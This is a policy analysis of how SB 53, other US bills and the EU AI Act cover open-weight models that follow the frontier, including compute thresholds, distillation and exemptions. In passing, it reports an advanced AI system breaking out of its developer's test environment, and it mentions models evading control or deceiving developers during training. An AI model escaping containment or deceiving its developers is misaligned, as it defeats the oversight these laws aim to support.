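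There are reasons to doubt that open models will keep following as closely. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had recorded, and AISI warned that it cannot predict from its results whether open-weight models will repeat them. A later Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests the gap could reach nine months. It does not explain where the number comes from, but it says the gap may grow because the US government has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms, Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases, and American companies have made their models harder to copy. According to 80,000 Hours, the US has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power.

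Four months is a reasonable estimate of the lag in general ability at the time of the May 2026 study, and six to seven months is better supported for hacking later that year. None of these studies measured the lag for help with biological weapons, where its length would matter just as much.

### How to estimate training compute

For many language models, outsiders can estimate with a simple formula whether training reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations or the EU's of 10^25:

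training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only the active ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10^24 operations, which by this formula corresponds to about 36 trillion tokens.

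Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters. At six operations per active parameter, training on each token takes about 294 billion operations. Training would therefore reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens and California's threshold of 10^26 at about 340 trillion. If Mistral used as much text as the estimate for Qwen3 implies, training would have taken 1.06 × 10^25 operations, just over the EU's threshold. Reaching California's would take more than nine times as much text.

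DeepSeek V4-Pro is even closer to the 10^25 threshold. Epoch AI puts it at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% below, and rates the estimate "likely", the middle grade between "confident" and "speculative". An estimate of this kind can easily be off by more than 3%, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

Kimi K3's total of 2.8 trillion parameters is not enough to calculate its training compute, because the formula uses only active parameters. As an illustration, if Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens and 3% of the parameters, or 84 billion, are active, training would have taken 1.8 × 10^25 operations. With the same number of tokens and about 9% of the parameters active, as in Qwen3-235B, it would have taken 5.7 × 10^25. Both results are above the EU's threshold and below California's, but they rest on assumed inputs and are not estimates of the compute Moonshot used. Epoch AI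 estimates that Kimi K2.5, released six months before K3, used about 5.8 × 10^24 operations.

The formula covers a single pass of training on a given body of text. It leaves out experiments, abandoned runs, and the computation used to produce artificial training data with other models. It also leaves out most of the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach models to reason, in which a model writes many attempted answers and learns from the successful ones. Whether the law covers a model as close to the threshold as V4-Pro could depend on which of these the law counts.

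Some inputs to estimates of training compute are little better than guesses. Epoch AI's notes on GLM-4, a 2024 model from Z.ai, combine the company's figure of ten trillion training tokens with an unsourced suggestion that the model had 200 billion parameters. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold. With 150 billion parameters, the model would be below it.

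### Who has crossed the thresholds

At least one existing model, Grok 4, probably reaches SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, although some commentary on the law claims that none does. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025. Epoch marks the estimate as speculative, but it would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to fall under the threshold. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold.

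The claim fits the leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 better. V4-Pro's estimated training compute is about a tenth of California's threshold, and the estimates for Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, are about a twentieth. The developers' nationality does not explain these low figures, since Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed model, used 1.5 × 10^25 operations.

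Counting how many models have crossed each threshold is harder, because Epoch AI lists no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the most capable models in its May study. Forecasts of how many models the thresholds would capture therefore have to be checked without compute figures for the models most likely to have crossed them.

### How followers match leaders with less compute

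Open-weight models can stay below a training-compute threshold and still match earlier closed models that were well above it. The comparison below pairs closed models with later open-weight models that had similar or higher scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Closed model | Score | Operations | Later open-weight model | Score | Operations |
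|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.0 | 2.1 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 142.0 | 3.3 × 10^25 | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 142.2 | 4.0 × 10^24 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.8 × 10^24 |

The three open-weight models used about a sixth, an eighth and an eleventh as much compute as the closed models they followed. By these estimates, all three closed models are above the EU's threshold and all three open-weight models are below it. If the open-weight models were tuned to public tests, the comparison overstates how capable they are, and the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. But the errors would have to be very large to remove the pattern.

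Better training methods explain part of the difference, through the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described. As methods improve, a fixed compute threshold still covers the strongest models but misses a growing share of the models that match last year's strongest.

Distillation is another way to follow a leading model. A developer sends the model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The follower can learn the leader's skills from fewer examples than it would need if it started from ordinary text. The formula for the follower's training compute also leaves out the compute the leader used to learn how to produce good answers.

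Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the catching up is due to distillation. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that the agencies' advisory accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Mozilla called the accusation "asserted, and unshown". Several Chinese laboratories deny that their progress depends on distillation.

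The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises the possibility that the accusation, if right, helps explain why Kimi K3 came so close to the leaders in general but did so badly at building attacks. The public versions of the leading American models have safeguards against requests for such attacks, so a developer copying their answers might collect plenty of good code but few working exploits. If so, an access limit would slow the spread of the dangerous skill to followers as well as delay misuse of the leader's own model. This is a conjecture, since Kimi K3 could also trail on exploits because they are harder.

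Because of distillation, the lag also depends partly on how well leading companies guard against copying. They can make followers use more of their own compute by detecting mass copying or hiding their models' reasoning. A duty to guard against copying could therefore help preserve the lead, as a duty to guard the weights against theft does.

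## Open-weight models under SB 53 and other American laws

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, but most of the leading ones of 2025 and 2026 appear to fall outside the law because their developers used too little computing power to train them. A developer that used more could still be free of the law's main duties if its revenue was low enough.

### Two tiers of developers

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer when it begins training a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, even if it never releases the model. Its affiliates' revenue counts toward the $500 million that makes it a large frontier developer. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same controlling owner.

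| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
| New models | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
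| Models used inside the company | No duty | Send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Public statements | Make no materially false claims about catastrophic risk | Make none about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not silence or punish staff who report serious dangers | Provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Fines | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

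The penalties section in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a full copy of the act in a database of AI laws, names only large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but that section sets no fine for failing to do so. The developer's employees can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Redactions make it less likely that followers will learn how to build a better model from a published report, but they can also leave the public less informed.

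### Publishing weights counts as deployment

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Anyone who downloads a model's weights can do all of these things, so a developer that publishes a frontier model's weights must produce a report by the day of release. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments.

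The act does not forbid the release. The safety framework must describe how the company secures "unreleased model weights", but the company can still decide which weights to release.

Some of SB 53's duties have little effect once a developer has published a model's weights. The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but it will discover few incidents if it cannot see how people run the model. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that causes death or injury, which is hard to apply when the developer allows anyone to download and alter them.

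The act also does little about people who retrain a published model. On the plainest reading, a company is a frontier developer only if it used the 10^26 operations itself, so a small company that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards with a little extra training does not qualify. The duties stay with the original developer, which can no longer control the copy.

### Which followers escape

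Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The act leaves open whether it also includes failed runs or the computation that other models used to produce training data. A developer that distils a leading developer's model therefore has to count its own computation, but apparently not the leading developer's.

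Most of the open-weight followers would stay below the threshold even if reinforcement learning were counted. If DeepSeek's V4-Pro used twice as much computation as Epoch AI estimates, it would still reach only a fifth of the threshold.

A follower that crosses the compute threshold but earns $400 million a year must publish basic facts about its model and report incidents, but it does not have to write a safety framework or disclose the results of its risk tests. Revenue includes that of affiliates, so a large group cannot avoid the upper tier by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary. Alibaba would easily exceed the revenue threshold, but Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max model was trained with well below the threshold amount of compute.

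OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is far below the threshold, so SB 53 would not require OpenAI to publish a transparency report for it, however large the company's other models are. The law's whistleblower protection is wider and, in the full text that AGORA reproduces, covers dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier developer builds. An employee who assesses risks at such a company could warn the state about a small open-weight model and still be protected.

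California's reach over foreign developers is less certain. The act defines a frontier developer as "a person" who has trained a frontier model, without requiring an office or customers in California, so its wording could apply to a company in Beijing. But only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines, and American courts generally hear a case against a foreign company only if it has deliberately done enough business in the state. A Chinese developer that sells access to Californian companies would be easier to sue than one that only uploads its weights to an international platform. Even if California won, it might be unable to collect the fine from a developer with no American assets.

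SB 53 also places no duties on platforms that host weights or on businesses that use them. A foreign developer could ignore the law while people in California kept downloading its model. The critics are right that the state has little power over such a developer, even one above both thresholds.

### What the legislature intended

Legislators knew that the law would miss developers behind the frontier. In finding (k), one of the statements of purpose at the start of the act, they wrote that the law should track the frontier of AI research and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". In finding (n), they added that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

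These findings impose no duties, but they support the defenders' view of SB 53 as a source of early warning.

Another weakness of the plan in finding (n) is that a new law could come too late. Somebody first has to notice that models behind the frontier are becoming dangerous, and SB 53 only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold. Legislators would therefore depend mainly on warnings from the leading developers. SB 53 took almost nine months to become law, from its introduction on 7 January 2025 to the governor's signature on 29 September. If a leading developer disclosed a dangerous capability and an open-weight model followed in four to seven months, a law that took as long to pass would come after the weights were released. To act in time, legislators would have to start before any model had the capability, based on a forecast.

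The act also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must take into account the views of the open-source community, among others. It must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check who is covered. Such checks are difficult with a compute threshold when the leading companies do not disclose their training compute.

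The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. It is instructed to keep the definitions aimed at models "at the frontier" and at "well-resourced" developers. The review could lead to a better test than training compute, but it is not meant to extend the definitions to the followers that finding (n) describes.

### When an open model gives the same answer

What large developers must assess under SB 53 depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

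- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct equivalent to certain serious crimes, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This might not cover an attack in which criminals closely supervised a model while it helped them break into a power company, however much the model contributed.

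The definition excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". The act uses "foundation model" to mean a general-purpose model of any size. Suppose a leading model explains a difficult step in growing a pathogen. The exclusion applies if a textbook explains that step equally well, but not if the only other source is an open-weight model.

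This wording stops the exclusion from growing as followers catch up. A leading developer cannot use the exclusion to drop a danger from its risk assessments just because somebody has published a model that gives the same answer. But the developer could still argue that its own model no longer "materially" contributes to the danger once everyone can get the same help for free. It is also unclear whether the exclusion would apply if somebody copied the open-weight model's answer onto an ordinary website, which might then count as another source.

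### SB 1047 and the other state laws

California's earlier attempt, SB 1047, would have required more than disclosure from developers. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill had the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sought damages if a developer broke these duties and such harm followed.

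A duty of care would affect open-weight developers more than SB 53 does. Because they cannot withdraw a model or monitor its users after release, they would have to take whatever care the law required before publishing the weights. SB 53 lets the state fine large developers for failing to publish required documents, report safety incidents or follow their own frameworks, or for making false statements, but it does not itself make them liable for harm their models cause.

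Other states have mostly followed SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill, HB 286, with SB 53's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It would have required safety plans and incident reports, as well as child-protection plans from some chatbot providers. The bill died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

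Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly audits, so large developers are no longer the only source of evidence for their own compliance. The audits make information about the leading developers more reliable but provide none about developers outside the law. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act would have reached some followers by covering models distilled from a frontier model. New York revised the bill before it became final, so the law taking effect in January 2027 may not cover such models.

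A distillation clause could cover a developer that stays under the compute threshold by training on a leading model's outputs. But the regulator would have to prove the distillation, and the dispute over whether Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 shows how hard that can be.

### The federal bills

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of a broad federal AI law that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws. Fiefia was one of 203 state legislators who signed a letter against the draft. At a December panel, he said of such a freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

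In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It uses California's compute threshold but different financial tests. A large frontier developer is one that, over the previous three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they follow their frameworks, and very large ones would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

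SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" model, but it is unclear whether this includes publishing the weights of a model already available through an API. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification. It would also cover models made available "in interstate or foreign commerce", which would give federal authorities a clearer claim over foreign developers than SB 53 gives California. Its fines would apply to every frontier developer, not just the large ones.

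The FRONTIER Act's incident rules are also broader than SB 53's. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, or if the resulting harm amounts to a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would require a loss of control to be reported within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt. When the bill came out, Rep. Obernolte's office quoted Erin Houchin, one of the bill's sponsors, on an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

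The bill would be weaker than SB 53 in one respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons only if the assistance "is not publicly available", with no exception for help from other AI models. A leading developer could argue that help from its model stops counting once an open-weight model offers the same help to everyone. Elsewhere, however, the definition repeats California's narrower exclusion, which is hard to reconcile with this broader one.

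The Commerce Department official in charge could raise the compute and financial thresholds but not lower them. Reaching a given capability takes less compute and money over time, so these thresholds will miss more of the developers that follow the frontier.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Such an order could stop a developer from publishing weights, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

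As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws it had in mind. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November she released a revised outline that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one. She had not yet released the full text.

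None of this was law in December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. They also describe a proposal by the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for liability rules and a government power to halt the release of models that pose catastrophic risks. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees interest in such rules in both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

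President Trump has also tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. His December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that neither this order nor the administration's later proposals are statutes. SB 53 therefore remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

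### Regulating firms instead of models

A compute threshold makes the law's coverage depend on how a developer trained a particular model. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, and Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office after co-writing the 2025 paper on SB 1047's approach, would base coverage on the company instead. They give the example of a law that covers any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI.

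They argue that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is, and that it is getting worse. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many leading models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have been below SB 1047's threshold. Models like it improve when they use more compute to answer a question, and a training-compute threshold doesn't count that compute. Companies could also train models just below the threshold. A law triggered by dangerous capabilities instead would give developers a reason not to look for them.

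A company can also create dangers that do not come from any one model. It might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its security systems. Or it might run hundreds of small models that together are more dangerous than one large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules that cover these activities, and they expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the technology.

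SB 53 partly follows this approach. A company comes under the law by training a frontier model, but its revenue determines most of its duties, and the framework has to cover matters such as internal governance. The invented companies below show how much the choice of test matters. Their annual revenue and AI spending stay constant for three years.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | AI spending | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act | $1 billion spending test |
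|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 3 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $30 billion | Upper tier | Highest tier | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $100 million | $2 billion | Lower tier | Middle tier | Covered |
| Rich follower | 3 × 10^25 | $100 billion | $5 billion | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Lean follower | 1 × 10^25 | $50 million | $300 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

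A spending test would cover the rich follower, and could also apply to a small open-weight model from a leader. But none of the three tests covers the lean follower, even if it publishes a model that matches the leader's from a few months earlier. Falling costs also weaken both spending and compute thresholds.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this objection. They write that regulating the leading firms might not be enough if models well behind the frontier could help many people build biological weapons. They still consider such regulation necessary, because the newest models could pose dangers that older ones don't, such as deceiving their developers during training. If only a few firms behind the frontier built the dangerous models, a separate law could cover those firms, but they expect that situation to be short-lived.

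For the rest, they admit they have no "very good answer". Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and they doubt such limits would work without close cooperation between governments. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They add that the most advanced models are likely to be especially useful for that defence, so governments would still have to decide how to regulate the firms that build them.

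## Open-weight models under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act covers more of the models that follow the frontier than California's law does. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the European Commission can add models that fall below it. The Act exempts open-source models only from duties to provide documentation and to appoint a representative in the EU, and the exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk.

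### What open-source developers are excused from

The Act's basic duties apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. Training a model with about a billion parameters can take that many operations.

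Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt open-source providers from the first two Article 53 requirements and from appointing a representative. The reasoning is that publishing the weights and architecture already makes a model fairly transparent. Published weights reveal little about the training data, though, so open-source providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary.

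Providers can meet these remaining duties poorly. AI Accountability Lab's *Ministral 3 3B* assessed Mistral's training-data summary for a small open model and gave it 58% for transparency, partly because the summary did not list the websites Mistral had crawled.

The provider of an open-source model with systemic risk has all the duties above and those in Article 55. For a Chinese developer, losing the exemption from appointing a representative may matter most, because the regulator then has somebody in Europe to deal with.

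### What counts as open source

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model with published weights qualifies for the exemption only if its licence lets anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute it without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research, charges large users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. A licence may forbid dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate and doesn't single out particular groups. The developer may sell optional support or a premium version, but it can't make its own paid service the only way to access the model.

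Mistral's last two large models probably fall on opposite sides of this line. Mistral AI's *Mistral 3* says Large 3 was released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Its successor, Large 4, has a stricter licence, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Anyone may retrain the model and use it commercially, but a company that wants to offer it to others as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. Under the guidelines' criteria, that restriction rules out the exemption, so Mistral would have to provide the full documentation for Large 4 even if the model carried no systemic risk.

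### How a model enters the systemic-risk category

Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before training starts and to give notice then if the estimate is over the threshold.

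The guidelines also specify how to count training data produced by other models, which SB 53 leaves open. If the data is not public, the developer must count the operations used to generate it, including those for data it later discarded. It need not count the operations used to train the model that generated the data. A follower that distils a leading model therefore counts the operations used to generate the data but not those used to train the leading model, which are usually far more numerous.

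These rules could decide whether DeepSeek's V4-Pro is covered. Epoch AI's estimate for that model is 3 × 10^23 operations short of the 10^25 threshold. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 operations to generate each token. If DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on three trillion private tokens generated by such a model, and Epoch's estimate leaves out the compute used to generate them, the total would reach the threshold. The guidelines also accept estimates with an error of up to 30%, so DeepSeek could report Epoch's 9.7 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was nearly 1.3 × 10^25.

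A provider above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption under Article 52(2) by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption. This is particularly sensible for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

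The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that the Act recognises that release strategies and removable safeguards affect systemic risk, so publishing the weights could itself count in favour of designation.

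When the Commission designates a model in this way, the provider's extra duties begin only once the provider learns of the decision. If the Commission first becomes concerned about an open-weight model after its release, anyone may already have a copy. Designation could still require documentation, incident reports and a European representative, but it would come too late to require an evaluation before release.

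### Whether followers can escape as the frontier moves

Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this level to change as capabilities increase. In Toner's terms, the EU has chosen a frontier target, although some of the dangers it wants to prevent depend on a fixed level of capability.

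Suppose a leading model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and six months later a follower publishes a model that can do the same. By then the leaders have more capable models. If the follower used less than 10^25 operations to train its model, no presumption applies, and the Commission would have to show that the model was equivalent to the current leaders in capability or impact. If it used more, the follower could submit benchmark results showing that its model trails theirs. The faster the leaders improve, the easier it is for the follower to argue in either case that its model falls short of theirs, even though it is as dangerous as the earlier leading model was.

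Article 3(65) of the Act limits systemic risk to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A developer could therefore argue that a danger no longer counts as systemic once less advanced models also pose it.

This could already matter for the best open models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, drafters of the EU's Code of Practice gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic-risk duties. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, similar to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model than o3. GLM-5.2 may therefore be more capable than o3, which plainly had these duties a year earlier, but Z.ai could argue that GLM-5.2 does not have them because it is not one of the most advanced models of 2026. If its training took less than 10^25 operations, as Epoch AI estimates for the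 earlier GLM-4.7, Z.ai would need to make this argument only if the Commission acted first.

The loophole is narrower than the definition suggests. The test in the guidelines is whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, which could include one that trails by a few months, but they do not specify how far behind is too far. Kimi K3 would be a hard case, because it came close to the best closed model on a general index but fell far behind at building browser attacks. The Commission could cite the general score to argue that K3 is among the most advanced models, and Moonshot could cite the failed attacks to argue that it is not.

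A model far behind the frontier could also qualify through its impact, for example if very many people used it. This is probably the Commission's best legal means of regulating a dangerous follower, although it would be less useful against a model that only a few criminals used.

A model already in the category is harder to remove. Under the guidelines, a provider can contest the compute presumption when it notifies the Commission, and the model is compared with others at that time. If the Commission designated a model as equivalent to the leaders, its provider can ask for a reassessment every six months, but the guidelines describe no similar procedure for older models that entered through the compute threshold. A leading developer could therefore keep the category's duties for a model released in January, while a follower that releases an equally capable model in November never acquires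 them.

The Commission can change the threshold or add benchmarks by a delegated act, an EU rule that fills in details of a law. It could use this power to cover models trained with less compute. But under the Act, such changes are meant to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, so they are an awkward way to regulate a danger that stays the same while the state of the art advances.

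### Firms that alter someone else's model

Most people who retrain an open-weight model do not become its provider. The European Commission's indicative threshold for becoming one is a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't determine or estimate that figure and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Retraining a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

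A company that builds extensively on an open model could take on duties that the original developer never had. Suppose a European firm used another 3.3 × 10^24 operations to improve V4-Pro's weights. That is just over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for the original, so the firm would become the provider of the new model. Under the guidelines, the firm should also count the compute that produced the original weights. The total would be 1.3 × 10^25 operations, and the Act would presume systemic risk.

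The compute limit is only an indication. The underlying test is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing a model's safeguards might do that with very little compute. The Commission could in principle treat someone who publishes a model with its safeguards removed as the provider of that version, but this would not help much against an anonymous uploader.

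The guidelines justify the one-third limit partly on the ground that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer can foresee the effects of some smaller modifications. People routinely remove safeguards from open models, so a developer assessing a model before release should assume that people will remove its safeguards too.

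### Which duties an open-weight developer can meet

The European Commission's published answers on these rules list four main duties under Article 55 for models with systemic risk. The table shows what a developer that publishes weights can do about each.

| Duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | Can test it with and without safeguards | Can test its own copy and modified versions it finds |
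| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Can leave out dangerous data, train refusals, release in stages or hold back a version | Can publish an improved version, but users can keep the old one |
| Track and report serious incidents | Can report failures during testing | Sees incidents on its own service, but otherwise relies on outsiders |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure | Can guard the weights against theft | Has nothing left to guard for that model, only for unreleased ones |

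Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the Commission accepted as adequate. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories commit to writing a safety framework and recognise that they need to evaluate a model throughout its life and continuously assess whether their safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes assessment before a model reaches the market and monitoring afterwards. Some duties are lighter for models similar to ones already available.

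A safety framework template from METR (2025) illustrates the work involved, with sections on qualified evaluation teams, reports on each model, risks from using models inside the company, independent outside evaluators, monitoring after release and preparation for serious incidents. An open-weight developer can do nearly all of this, but it can't monitor everyone who uses the model.

A restrictive licence could fill part of the gap. Companies need Mistral's permission to host Mistral Large 4 for others, so Mistral could require them to report incidents or install updates. It could not require this of companies hosting Large 3, whose licence lets anyone host it for others without permission. The conditions that qualify a developer for the open-source exemption can therefore make the systemic-risk duties harder to meet.

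The Act does not prohibit publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk, but the European Commission expects safeguards to be "effective, adequate, and proportionate" throughout the model's life. If a developer concludes from its own assessment that a model is acceptable only while the company can monitor users and close accounts, it probably could not publish the weights and still comply. The duty to reduce risk would then in effect limit access to the weights, which SB 53 does only if the developer's own framework requires it.

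### What a recall can achieve

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to reduce a model's risks or recall it from the market. The developer of an open-weight model can remove the weights from its own pages, close its service and stop licensing the model to hosts, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

A recall would have more effect on businesses. A bank or hospital is unlikely to keep using a model after the regulator has told its developer to withdraw it, because of the legal and reputational risk. A recall could therefore reduce harm from accidents and from flaws in products built on the model, but criminals would ignore it. The Commission can do most against misuse before release, when it can still persuade a developer to delay publication or change the model.

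The Act applies no matter where the provider is based. The European Commission counts uploading a model to a public repository for direct download in the EU as placing it on the market, and treats the developer who uploads it, not the platform, as the provider. A developer can avoid this by clearly excluding the EU from distribution and use. A company that then builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider instead.

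The maximum fine for a provider is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with revenue below €500 million, so a developer with revenue of €50 million could face a fine of up to 30% of its revenue. Such a company would face no fine under SB 53. But the EU would have the same difficulty as California in collecting from a firm that has no assets within its reach and doesn't mind losing the market.

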